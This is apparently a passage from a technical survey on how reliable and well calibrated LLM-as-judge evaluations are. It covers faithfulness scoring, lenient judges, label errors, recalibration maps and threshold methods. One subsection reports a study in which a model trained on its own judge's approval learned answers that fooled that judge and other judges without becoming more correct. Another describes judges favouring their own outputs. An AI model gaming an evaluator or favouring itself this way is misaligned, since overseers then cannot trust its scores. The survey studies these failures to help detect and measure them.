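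On harder pairs, the judge's choices change as well. If the content favoured one answer by only 1.5 to 1, the doubling for firmer wording would always decide the verdict. With the false answer worded more firmly in two thirds of pairs, the judge would then be right only a third of the time. This matches what Lukassen and colleagues observed: most of their cues mainly reversed verdicts that the decision model was already unsure of.

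The same judge can therefore look well calibrated on one test set and badly calibrated on another. Before their training, the models in *LACIE* sounded about equally sure whether they were right or wrong, as in the second row. The third row could arise when a judge compares a model that expresses its uncertainty with one that sounds confident despite it.

### When a hedge deserves credit

If the judge's task is only to say whether an answer is correct, a hedge should make no difference. If its task is to say which answer serves the reader better, a hedge has value when it reports real uncertainty. Suppose a reader takes an assertive answer as 95% sure and a hedged one as 60% sure. The Brier reward, 1 minus the squared error of that probability, then gives:

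| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | .998 | .098 |
| Hedged | .840 | .640 |

Fein and colleagues propose the same order. Hedging raises a writer's average score only when the writer has reason to doubt the answer. A writer who is right 60% of the time averages .76 by hedging and .64 by sounding sure, while one who is right 95% of the time averages .83 and .95, respectively.

The training preferences in *LACIE* rank a wrong answer that sounds unsure above a correct answer that sounds unsure, because they reward confidence that matches correctness rather than correctness itself. This ranking makes sense for teaching a model to express its confidence, but a judge choosing which answer to show someone should not adopt it.

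A judge usually sees only one answer and can't tell whether the doubt it expresses is real. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier work on hedging had not distinguished performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of uncertainty. The wording of a hedge may not help much either. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the internal confidence behind a given hedge varied substantially between datasets, and that different hedges generally did not correspond to clearly different levels of confidence. To establish that a hedge was real, a judge would need evidence beyond the answer, such as whether the model contradicts itself when asked again or how often its hedged answers have been right.

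A judge that rewarded every hedge, justified or not, would teach models to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by allowing more hedges in longer descriptions and multiplying the reward by e^−0.1, or about 0.90, for each hedge over the limit. Five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%. Because the method only counts phrases, a justified hedge over the limit lowers the reward as much as an unjustified one.

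## Problems in scoring factual faithfulness

Most answers in the experiments on wording made a single claim. A summary or report can make dozens, and a judge of faithfulness has to decide whether the source supports all of them.

### Splitting a response into claims

Usually, a model splits the response into short claims, a judge checks each claim against the source, and the score is the share of claims the judge found supported. FActScore, a 2023 method that *Averaging Bias* describes, checks biographies this way, one "atomic fact" at a time. Other methods check whole sentences, or generate questions from the summary and test whether the source gives the same answers.

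The share of claims that the source supports is fairly robust to judging errors. Suppose the source supports 18 of a response's 20 claims, so the true share is 90%. If the judge is right on 95% of supported and unsupported claims alike, the expected score is (18 × .95 + 2 × .05) / 20, or 86%.

Many benchmarks apply a stricter rule, under which a response is faithful only if the source supports every claim in it. Judging errors then add up quickly. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n verdicts are right is .95^n:

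| Claims in the response | All verdicts right | A response with one unsupported claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | over 99% |

A judge that reports 95% confidence in each of 20 verdicts is calibrated on individual claims if about 95% of such verdicts are right. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is the product of the 20 figures, about 36%, so using their average of 95% instead would overstate that chance by 59 points. But a judge that misreads one passage may misjudge every claim that depends on it. When errors cluster in this way, the chance that all the verdicts are right lies somewhere between 36% and 95%.

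The strict rule also makes "unfaithful" verdicts much less reliable than "faithful" ones. A single false flag is enough to fail a fully supported response, so the middle column is also the chance that such a response passes. Suppose half of a set of 20-claim responses are fully supported and the rest contain one unsupported claim each. The judge's "faithful" verdicts are then right 95% of the time, but its "unfaithful" verdicts are right only 60% of the time.

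A judge may correctly rate a response "unfaithful" for the wrong reason. The judge rates 98% of the 20-claim responses that contain an unsupported claim unfaithful, but it flags that claim and no other in only 36% of them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests judges on deliberately incomplete records, scores each finding by the reason the judge gives, because a judge can easily flag something for the wrong reason.

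Real judges can be less accurate than the one in this example. In *Averaging Bias*, an annotator checked five open models' verdicts on 492 sentences from summaries. The most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst disagreed on up to 29%. If Qwen3-32B's errors were independent, it would judge every sentence in an eight-sentence summary correctly only 29% to 43% of the time.

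### Judges without a reference

A judge of truthfulness often has neither a source nor a reference answer (a known correct answer to compare against). Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied this in three languages. They first tested how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without one, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the effect was typically smaller. A comparison with human annotations suggests that the changes were generally improvements.

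Part of the explanation is that judges may not know the correct answer. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges without a reference agreed closely with human experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. On other questions, a judge can only assess plausibility, and most answers from a good model look plausible. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) gives a similar reason why 12 judges' ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

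The size of the handicap depends on the task. On 500 pairs in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with no help had a balanced accuracy of .645, where guessing gives .5. Supplying the relevant knowledge raised this to .852, and supplying the reference answer instead raised it to .919. Some of the reference's advantage comes from the test's design, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to match them.

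Many judges are still generous in 2026. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges. The verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so judges tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. A smaller group of judges, including GPT-5.2, was strict.

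In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), every judge except GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than human experts. On average, Grok 4.3 scored only 2 points too high, but its scores were off by 13 points in either direction, the most of the five judges. A small average bias can therefore hide large errors on individual responses.

A generous judge marks many wrong answers "correct", so its "correct" verdicts tend to fall below the diagonal on a calibration curve. Its "incorrect" verdicts are rarer and may be quite reliable, so the two verdicts need separate curves here too.

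### How a generous judge can look accurate

The clearest measurements of generosity come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the invalid feedback gave incorrect suggestions, and about a fifth referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

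Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% assesses 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 100 are invalid. It accepts 864 of the 900 valid pieces and catches 25 of the 100 invalid ones, so its accuracy is 89%, slightly lower than the 90% it would get by accepting everything.

The next table shows what happens to the same judge when more of the outputs are invalid:

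| Share invalid | Outputs accepted | Accuracy | "Valid" verdicts that are right | "Invalid" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 89% | 92% | 41% |
| 30% | 90% | 75% | 75% | 73% |
| 50% | 86% | 61% | 56% | 86% |

If the judge reports 92% confidence in its "valid" verdicts, those verdicts are perfectly calibrated in the first row and overconfident by 36 points in the last, even though only the outputs being judged have changed. A developer who tests a judge on outputs from a strong model and then uses it on a weaker one will therefore trust it too much. The problem is hard to detect from the share of outputs that the judge accepts, which falls by only 8 points while the share of valid outputs falls by 40.

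Plain accuracy can also favour the less useful judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. If 10% of outputs were invalid, its accuracy would be 81%, 8 points below that of the judge in the table, even though it catches more than twice as many invalid outputs.

A simple majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, presumably because most of them missed the same errors. Jain and colleagues raised this to only 30.9% by rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid, a rule that still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so it may not suit other data.

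These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers only one task, assessing feedback on code. The judge was given the program and the failing tests, so a judge can be far too lenient even when it has the evidence it needs.

### Incomplete references

A reference answer reduces wrong acceptances but can cause wrong rejections. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It wrongly rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and wrongly accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect. Its "correct" verdicts were right 99% of the time, but its "incorrect" verdicts were right only 72% of the time. The judge was too strict, and tended to reject accurate answers that were less specific than the official ones.

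References can also leave out correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that annotators judged factually correct but that were marked wrong in a dataset because they didn't match its references. LLM judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores of .29 to .34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them .65 to .78. Among 624 answers, grading against the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. A match with a reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

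The problem is worse when many answers are acceptable, as with summaries. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given a good reference summary flagged more of the correct sentences in other summaries. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so the evidence for this harm is thin.

### References that contradict the judge

Even a complete reference helps little if the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and told them to grade by the reference. In some tests they replaced the correct reference with a false one, so the judges should have passed an answer that matched the false reference and failed the originally correct answer.

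The table gives the percentage of right verdicts on science questions, with a random answer of the same type as the false reference:

| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Half of the answers should have passed, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored below that, so it must have accepted the original answer in at least 28% of the tests where that answer contradicted the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so stronger models may have less of this weakness. Size alone didn't remove it, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

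The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause. A judge's accuracy barely changed when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. Accuracy fell more when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more for permanent facts than for fast-changing ones. This last result is somewhat reassuring, because real conflicts often arise when a fact has changed since the judge's training.

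Changing the judge's instructions helped only a little. With GPT-4o on the science questions, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss from 49 points to 34. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the loss to 66, because the judge's reasoning tended to lead back to its own answer. Step-by-step reasoning did help when the false references were more plausible.

These errors would disappear if responses were scored for truth, but they matter when the task is to check a response against a supplied document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites earlier work in which citation judges made the opposite error, accepting claims that the cited passage did not support. A judge with prior knowledge that a claim is true may not notice that it is missing from the passage.

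Lee and colleagues did not measure the judges' confidence, but the failures were worst on well-known, stable facts, where a judge is presumably most confident. If so, many of the errors would fall in the highest-confidence bins of a faithfulness curve and lower the curve there.

### Judging one's own outputs

Developers often use a model to judge outputs from the same model or a close relative. If it gives its own answers higher scores, that could be favouritism, or its answers could simply be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations by comparing nine judges' scores with human scores for the same 5,364 outputs. Leaving out terms for the criterion and for related models, they assumed that

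judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ × (1 if the output is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + error.

Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores, and γ is the amount the judge adds when scoring its own output. In their example, β is .8 and γ is .25, so if two outputs both have a human score of .5, the judge gives .65 to its own and .40 to the other.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs and those of other models in the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, while Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down. Self-preference varies between judges, so evaluators have to test each one for it.

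The method depends on the human scores being a good measure of quality. Each was an average of three ratings, but the raters' agreement beyond chance was low (.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If a model's outputs are better in ways the raters missed, the formula will count some of that quality as favouritism. All nine judge models are also old by 2026 standards.

Self-preference distorts the calibration curve only for pairs that include one of the judge's own answers, so a curve drawn from other models' answers would not reveal it. For example, a bonus of .5 on the logit scale would give an otherwise undecided judge 62% confidence in its own answer. A reference answer may help, since *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges given one, though it tested even older models.

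### Training against a judge without a reference

All these weaknesses become more serious when a judge's verdicts are the reward in training, because the model being trained can learn which errors the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference answer. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted and less likely to write the kind it had rejected. An answer key not used in training showed how many answers were correct.

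After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The judge did not become more lenient in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers instead of its approval, so the cause was the reward and not the training method.

Zhou reports that the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, while it accepted about 96% of correct ones throughout. These figures imply that its accuracy fell from about 48% to 27%, and its AUROC from .66 to .53. A calibration curve measured before training would therefore have been of little use for predicting the judge's reliability afterwards.

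The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of the wrong answers, up from 76%, and the larger Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let through 55%. When Zhou used this three-judge panel as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three.

How far the acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If a is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

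acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)f − am,

which can never be more than 1 − a. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason first and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where it was right 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that are hard for the model in training.

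The most effective remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the given one. On a subset of 128 problems, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The judge could solve most of these problems, but seeing an answer first evidently biased its judgments.

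This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge more misleading, because most of its solutions were wrong. The remedy also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, unlike summaries or essays. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so they are stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in current systems.

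### Errors in the labels

A calibration curve also depends on the labels that decide which verdicts count as right. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random and a judge is right 95% of the time. It agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

.95 × .90 + .05 × .10 = .86.

A judge that correctly reports 95% confidence will therefore look overconfident by 9 points. At other levels of confidence:

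| Confidence and true accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

Label errors flatten the calibration curve and distort it most at high confidence, where overconfidence is also most common. A 9-point gap at 95% confidence could come from a miscalibrated judge or from incorrect labels, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

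The calculation assumes that the judge and the labels err independently. The judge appears to be right 95% of the time if all its errors coincide with label errors, and 85% of the time if none do. A judge trained on similar human labels may share many of their errors and so look better than it is.

### Labels that follow the average

Errors in faithfulness labels do not seem to be random. Most benchmarks use one human label per summary, on the assumption that annotators apply a strict rule: a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tested this assumption on four benchmarks. Five LLM judges labelled each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not, and the researchers combined these labels by taking either the minimum or the mean. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0, which is the strict verdict, and the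 mean is .67.

On two of the benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, for example, the correlation was .47 with the mean and .39 with the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, the mean correlated better for three of the five judges. People therefore seem to accept many summaries that are mostly faithful.

Another possible explanation is that people did follow the strict rule, but errors by the LLM judges weakened the correlation with the minimum. A single false flag changes the minimum completely but the mean only slightly. The researchers calculated how high the judges' error rate could be before this became a problem, and all the measured rates were below that limit.

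They also looked for mislabelled summaries directly. Among summaries that people had called faithful, they picked out those in which every judge had flagged at least one sentence, then had an annotator review some of the sentences that all five had flagged:

| Benchmark | Faithful-labelled summaries flagged by all five judges | Reviewed sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
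| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The review was small, but it suggests that roughly 30% of the "faithful" labels in AggreFact-Other may be wrong. A similar test on individual claims within sentences showed the same pattern, so splitting summaries into sentences doesn't fully remove the bias.

People who label summaries mostly err by accepting unfaithful ones, which penalises strict judges. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of its verdicts and reports 95% confidence in each. It calls 200 summaries unfaithful and 800 faithful. If people wrongly accept 30% of the unfaithful summaries, regardless of the judge's verdict, only 67% of its "unfaithful" verdicts will match the labels, compared with 97% of its "faithful" verdicts. The judge will look badly overconfident when it calls a summary unfaithful.

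### Checking the labels again

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the labels of two other sets of summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary and identified any unsupported words. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

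When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. In SummEval, the reviewers confirmed all 34 errors that both models had reported in summaries labelled faithful. This fits the pattern in *Averaging Bias*, where people overlook local errors.

The new labels raised Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C from 88% to 96%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%. If Gemini's confidence had been 95% on every summary, it would have looked overconfident by 7 points under the old labels and underconfident by 1 point under the new ones. The gains on SummEval were smaller, at 4 and 2 points. They are partly estimates because the reviewers saw fewer than half of the disputed cases.

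The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and they could see the models' verdicts and reasons, which may have swayed them. They did not always defer to the models, since they sided with GPT-5 Mini in only 4 of the 22 cases where it was alone in its verdict. But they reviewed only disagreements, so a wrong label that both models agreed with was never corrected. Both design choices tend to make the models look better, so the true gains may be smaller. A fairer check would hide the models' verdicts from the reviewers and include a random sample of cases where both models agreed with the label.

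Generating errors artificially avoids human labelling but introduces other problems. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English test set in which a model wrote unfaithful answers to pair with factual ones. A length limit meant for the judge's replies also applied to the model writing the answers, and cut some of them to a few words. The faulty items produced a statistically robust 32-point cross-lingual effect. Comparing answer lengths before running the judge would have exposed the mistake.

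## Correcting a judge's confidence and acting on it

A developer who has reliable labels for some of a judge's verdicts can often correct the judge's confidence without changing the judge. The developer fits a recalibration map, a function that turns the raw confidence into a corrected probability, usually by minimizing log loss on the labelled verdicts.

### Four recalibration maps

Most maps work on the logit scale. Let c be the raw confidence and logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts a logit back to a probability.

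*Temperature scaling* divides the logit by one fitted number, the temperature T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T).

A temperature above 1 moves confidences closer to 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them further away. A confidence of 50% stays the same at any temperature.

*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a slope a and a shift b:

corrected confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b).

The shift b lets Platt scaling correct a judge that is consistently too generous or too strict. With b = 0 and a = 1/T, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling.

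*Beta calibration* fits a weight for ln c, a separate weight for ln(1 − c), and a constant, so it can correct high and low confidence by different amounts. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down, without assuming a formula. Wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their average accuracy.

The invented judge of 1,000 pairs from the worked example earlier was right on 80% of its verdicts at 99% confidence. The temperature that fits its ten deciles best is about 2.4. The logit of .99 is 4.60, dividing by 2.4 gives 1.91, and σ(1.91) is .87. The table shows six of the deciles:

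| Raw confidence | Share truthful | Temperature, T = 2.4 | Platt, a = .34, b = .19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .52 | .50 | .51 | .55 |
| .63 | .58 | .56 | .59 |
| .75 | .66 | .61 | .64 |
| .87 | .74 | .69 | .70 |
| .96 | .79 | .79 | .78 |
| .99 | .80 | .87 | .85 |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from .101 to .034, and Platt scaling lowers it to .030. Both still leave the judge overconfident at its highest confidence levels, because its accuracy levels off in a way that neither formula can fit. Isotonic regression would reproduce the ten observed shares exactly, giving an ECE of zero. But each share has a margin of error of .08 to .10, so isotonic regression would partly be fitting noise. A fair test of any map needs labelled verdicts that were not used to fit it.

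### What an increasing map can't change

A strictly increasing map keeps verdicts in the same order of confidence. AUROC depends only on that order, so the correction doesn't change it, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves. The invented judge's 300 most confident verdicts are the same before and after temperature scaling, but their mean confidence falls from 96% to 80%, close to their accuracy of 79%.

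An increasing map therefore can't put a judge's verdicts in the right order if the judge is wrong most often when it is most confident. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of its verdicts at low confidence, 60% at medium confidence and 40% at high confidence, with equal numbers of each. Isotonic regression merges all three groups and assigns 57% to every verdict. The judge is now calibrated, but its confidence no longer distinguishes more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones. A decreasing map would order the verdicts correctly, and choosing the other answer whenever the judge is highly confident would be right in 60% of those cases. Both remedies assume that the judge will keep failing in the same way.

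Otherwise, a better ranking requires information that the raw confidence doesn't contain. This information might come from another judge, more runs, or a linear probe on the judge's hidden states.

### Choosing the best of several answers

An increasing map can do little for some uses, such as best-of-N selection. In this method, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026) tested best-of-N selection on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The study compared these scores with quality labels supplied with the data, so its main results concern quality in general, not truth.

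Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of .47 with the labels, but its recovery, the study's measure of usefulness, was only 21%. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves. If random picks had an average quality of .70 and the best picks averaged .90, a recovery of 21% would mean that the judge's picks averaged .742.

The overall correlation is misleading because some prompts get better answers than others. These differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Recognising easy prompts raises a judge's overall correlation, but doesn't help it choose between four answers to the same prompt. The correlation within prompts was .27.

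The study then applied isotonic regression to the scores of five judges on 500 prompts. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Correlation can rise because it depends on the spacing of the scores, but a strictly increasing map can't change which of four answers scores highest. Isotonic regression can merge different scores into ties, but it can't reverse their order. Adding answer length to the map changed some choices by breaking ties. Recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the judges' preferences matched the labels less often on pairs that weren't tied.

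Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When GPT-5 instead compared the two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But pairwise judging did worse than separate scores on a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery was 12% for pairwise judging and 26% for separate scores. With GPT-5 it was 69% and 80%, though on only 40 prompts.

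In the part of the study that used correctness as its standard, recovery was 30% on 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. Vague quality labels are therefore not the only cause of weak selection.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which prompts needed a second opinion. When GPT-5's top score was well ahead of the next, it was slightly more likely to be right, but its errors there tended to be more serious, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score worked better. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals to a perfect selector would have captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% when prompts were chosen by the gap between the top scores. The intervals were badly calibrated, since only 74% of them contained the label, but their widths were still useful for ranking the prompts.

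### Moving a map to a new task

A map fitted on one task may not suit another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, published in September 2026, tested this with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and code. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and stated the probability that the candidate was correct. Each transfer fitted a map for one judge on one task and tested it on another. Eight of the judges gave 448 transfers (8 judges × 8 tasks × 7 other tasks). The other five judges added 280, and repeating the first 448 with answers from a different model brought the total to 1,176.

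The study counts a transfer as harmful if the map gives a worse Brier score on the new task than raw confidence does. The table covers the first 448 transfers. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Map | Labels used to fit it | Mean change in Brier score | Harm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 from one other task | −.052 | .34 (.18 to .48) |
| Temperature | 24 from one other task | −.147 | .13 (.02 to .26) |
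| Temperature | all seven other tasks | −.163 | .17 (.03 to .37) |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −.136 | .12 (.00 to .31) |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −.171 | .09 (.00 to .24) |

The abstract compares the best harm rate, .09 for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task, with .34 for Platt scaling fitted on other tasks. That comparison changes both the labels and the calibration map. The new labels cut the harm rate from .34 to .12 with Platt scaling, but only from .13 to .09 with temperature scaling. Much of the advantage therefore comes from using a simpler map, which has fewer parameters to misestimate when labels are scarce. About a fifth of the Platt maps fitted on other tasks had a slope of nearly zero, so they gave almost every answer the same probability.

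The accuracy gap, defined here as the difference between two tasks in the share of candidate answers that are correct, barely predicted harm from Platt scaling. The correlation between the gap and the change in the Brier score was .25, with an interval from −.09 to .55, and it fell to .09 with answers from the second model. The gap would have looked more useful, with a correlation of .44, if the study had measured it on the same labels as the outcome. The judge's raw Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new task was a better predictor for both sets of answers.

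A small example from the study shows why the accuracy gap between tasks isn't enough to predict the old map's calibration error. A judge gives half the answers 25% and the other half 75%, and these scores match the share of correct answers exactly on the original task and on one new task. On a second new task, 75% of the answers scored at 25% are correct, and 25% of those scored at 75% are correct. Half of all the answers are correct on each of the three tasks, so the accuracy gap is zero for both new tasks, but the old map's calibration error is zero on the first and .50 on the second. Unlabelled answers couldn't reveal this difference, because the judge's scores are split the same way on both new tasks.

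Calibration maps fitted on another task may harm better judges more than weaker ones. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, raw confidence was better to begin with, and Platt scaling fitted on another task made it worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model tested, such scaling worsened the Brier score by .052 on average, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. The Claude result is only suggestive because it comes from a single judge.

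The audit has other limits:

- Each test used only 24 answers, and the 448 transfers reuse the same judges and tasks, which is why the intervals are so wide.
- The eight main judges are small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and smaller models still wrote the answers.
- On two tasks, summaries and TruthfulQA, the labels came from word overlap with a reference, and a small model decided borderline cases. For summaries, 65% of the answers were borderline.
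- All the tasks were in English, and all the verdicts were pointwise. Pairwise confidence might transfer differently.

In repeat analyses with ten different random splits, the harm rate for temperature scaling with 16 new labels never exceeded .16. The practical advice is therefore fairly reliable for judges like these, though the exact figure of .09 is not.

Recalibration can also make a previously chosen threshold unsuitable. The study used a fixed rule that accepted any answer with a probability of at least .50. Platt maps fitted on the other tasks lowered many probabilities below .50, so the rule accepted 37% of the answers instead of 74%, and the expected loss from its decisions rose from .507 to .728. Anyone who changes the map has to check the threshold again, preferably on labels from the task at hand.

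### Accepting verdicts above a threshold

If a judge were perfectly calibrated, accepting only verdicts with at least 90% confidence would keep errors to 10% or fewer on average. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that doesn't assume calibration. It uses labelled verdicts to find a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people at a chosen rate, and it either withholds a verdict on cases below it or passes them on.

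The method works better with a confidence score that ranks verdicts well, so Jung and colleagues also proposed *simulated annotators*. They put five examples of one person's preferences into the prompt and read the judge's token probabilities. They repeated this with examples from four other people and averaged the results, so disagreement between the simulated people lowers the confidence. If answer A gets probabilities of .9, .8, .6, .3 and .9 from the five prompts, the judge chooses A with a confidence of .70.

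The table shows the ECE on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers:

| Judge | Token probabilities | Stated percentage | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .217 | .215 | .095 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .293 | .306 | .058 |
| Mistral-7B | .374 | .414 | .075 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, AUROC rose from .64 with token probabilities to .72 with simulated people. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over five varied prompts, and real preferences seem to add a little. When the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with coin tosses, GPT-4 Turbo's ECE was still only .113.

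To set the threshold, the researchers choose α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the method fails. Suppose n labelled verdicts are at or above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on k of them. The observed rate k/n might be low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound, the largest rate R for which

P(a binomial count with n trials and rate R is at most k) ≥ δ.

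They start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step for as long as the bound stays at or below α. Here is an invented example with α = .10 and δ = .10:

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| .90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| .85 | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | 11.1% |

The method selects .90. Someone looking only at the observed rates would have chosen .85, where the true rate could easily exceed 10%.

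By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled verdicts, the judge agrees with people on at least a share 1 − α of the verdicts it accepts. This is an average over accepted verdicts, so agreement may be much lower for some types of question. The labelled verdicts must be drawn independently from the population the judge will work on. Even with no disagreements, it takes 22 labelled, accepted verdicts to show that the disagreement rate is below 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%.

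Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using 500 labelled verdicts, a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting every GPT-4 Turbo verdict with a token probability of at least .90 met the target in 42% of the splits. Their full method, which used a cascade from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, met it in 90.8% and accepted verdicts on 56% of the summaries. The two cheaper models made more than half of the accepted verdicts.

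The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human annotators, not truth. The same math would bound errors about truth if the labels recorded which answer was true.

### When agreement doesn't rise with confidence

Lowering the threshold step by step works best if agreement rises with confidence. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that agreement doesn't always rise with confidence, whether confidence is estimated from token probabilities or from simulated annotators. They argue that this undermines the guarantee.

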